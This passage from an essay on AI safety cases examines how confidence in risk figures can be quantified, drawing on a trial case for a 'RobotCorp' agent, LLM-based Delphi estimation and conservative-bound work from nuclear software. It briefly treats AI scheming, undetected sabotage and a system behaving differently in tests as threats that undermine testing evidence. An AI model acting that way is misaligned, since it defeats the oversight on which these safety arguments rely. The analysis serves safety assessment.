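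RobotCorp's top-level claim is that its agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The company halves this figure to allow for harm without human malice, then halves it again to get 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target, and Barrett and colleagues say that the argument for the 1 in 40,000 figure also needs more work, although the figures look more precise at each step.

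The company cannot show by observation alone that the rate is below 1 in 40,000. For 95% confidence, it would need about 120,000 three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years of use. It would therefore have to derive the rate from the performance of its safeguards. The safety case requires code checks to stop at least a proportion E of harmful changes, but E has no value yet because it is supposed to follow from allocations that nobody has made.

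RobotCorp is a trial of a method, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the agent is safe. During the trial they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. A target can help with the new decision before anyone has shown how to meet it. The danger is that a real company would keep the target and forget that it was meant for that decision.

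Where measurement is impossible, developers usually ask experts. Barrett and colleagues, working on a cyber-misuse safety case in 2025, worried that such estimates are subjective and hard for outsiders to reproduce. They tried the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, but used language models as the experts. Anyone can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning behind each number, which is an advantage over a meeting of people. But the estimates can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect a shared mistake, as when a wrong specification agrees with a wrong oracle. Barrett and colleagues think the method deserves further investigation, and found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a safety case even when the numbers were hard to justify.

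They also combined confidence in the parts of a case by two methods. The first multiplies the probabilities, which requires the parts to be independent. The second adds up the doubts, and it works however closely the parts' faults are linked. With 0.7% doubt about each of seven parts, for example, the total doubt is at most 4.9%. For a long argument, this total can be far too pessimistic.

Another approach is to ask the expert for very little and assume the worst about the rest. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) draws on the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor's main protection software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure, so the safety case was revised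 to rely on 1 in 1,000. At one stage people seemed to reason that, since they were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could treat the weaker one as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and always fails if it is false. The chance of failure on a given demand is then at most

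y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

An expert who claims a figure of 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, far more than "fairly confident" implies.

This has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula, with the probability of catastrophe set to 1 whenever the claim is false. It removes the need to estimate the hardest number, but the resulting upper limit on the risk can be too high to help anyone make a decision. For example, the reader of the invented cyberattack case had about 15% doubt about the argument. If she treated that as doubt about the claim, her upper limit on the risk would be about 15%.

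Evidence of successful operation can make the bound much lower. An expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 2,000 starts with a worst-case probability of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case is about 1 in 1,750. But Bishop and colleagues assume that the trials represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. The first assumption is false if the system behaves differently in tests, and the second is false if nobody notices its sabotage. In either case, the expert would have to go back to 1 in 95.

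Critics doubt that confidence can be usefully quantified at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by ordinary safety engineers. According to slides by Rushby (2017), the two NASA researchers examined 12 such proposals. They found that supporters of a technique usually present an example in which it gives a plausible answer, and seldom test it in a controlled experiment or against historical cases. Ord and colleagues' formula is a theorem and doesn't need such testing, but the probabilities people put into it do, and nobody has shown that readers of AI safety cases can estimate them well.

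Some industries avoid the problem by fixing the amount of checking. Rushby notes that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which require independence. The least critical of the four levels he lists has 26 objectives, five of which require independence. Barrett and colleagues observed in 2025 that frontier AI had no equivalent standard. Such a standard would also leave open whether following it makes a particular system safe, which is the question safety cases were meant to answer. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to show how badly assessments of highly critical systems can go wrong, even in industries with thorough and costly checks.

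The best way to defend the numbers is to use ranges and check which conclusions hold across them. In the cyberattack case, suppose the chance of an unsound argument is between 5% and 30%, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound is between 0.1% and 10%. The total risk is then between 1 in 6,900 and 1 in 33. That range is too wide to show whether the system meets a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. But all of it lies above the developer's 1 in 10,000, so we can conclude that the developer's figure is too low without a precise estimate.

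### What the division can still do

The division is still useful for deciding who should check what and how much access they need. These decisions depend on what would correct the suspected fault, so they can be right even if reviewers disagree about whether to call it a theory, modelling or calculation error.

The division also helps developers avoid fixing the wrong problem. A developer that responds to doubts about its main premise by running another thousand tests has misunderstood the objection, and the division gives critics a short way to explain why.

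A reviewer should not treat the threefold division as a complete list of faults. Before sorting anything, she should ask what the claim means, whether it follows from the sub-claims, which version of the system it covers, and whether that system helped to produce the evidence. She should also check what happens when the parts work together. In the RobotCorp case, she would find the mismatch between three months and a product's lifetime, and the missing allowance for direct attacks, before reading any test results.

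The threefold division works worst as a way to calculate a final risk figure by multiplying three estimates. Readers can use the formula to show that a stated risk is too low, or that improving one part of an argument would help more than improving another over a wide range of assumptions. They cannot use it to settle a decision when reasonable changes to their estimates change the answer, as happens with the 1 in 1,000 ceiling.
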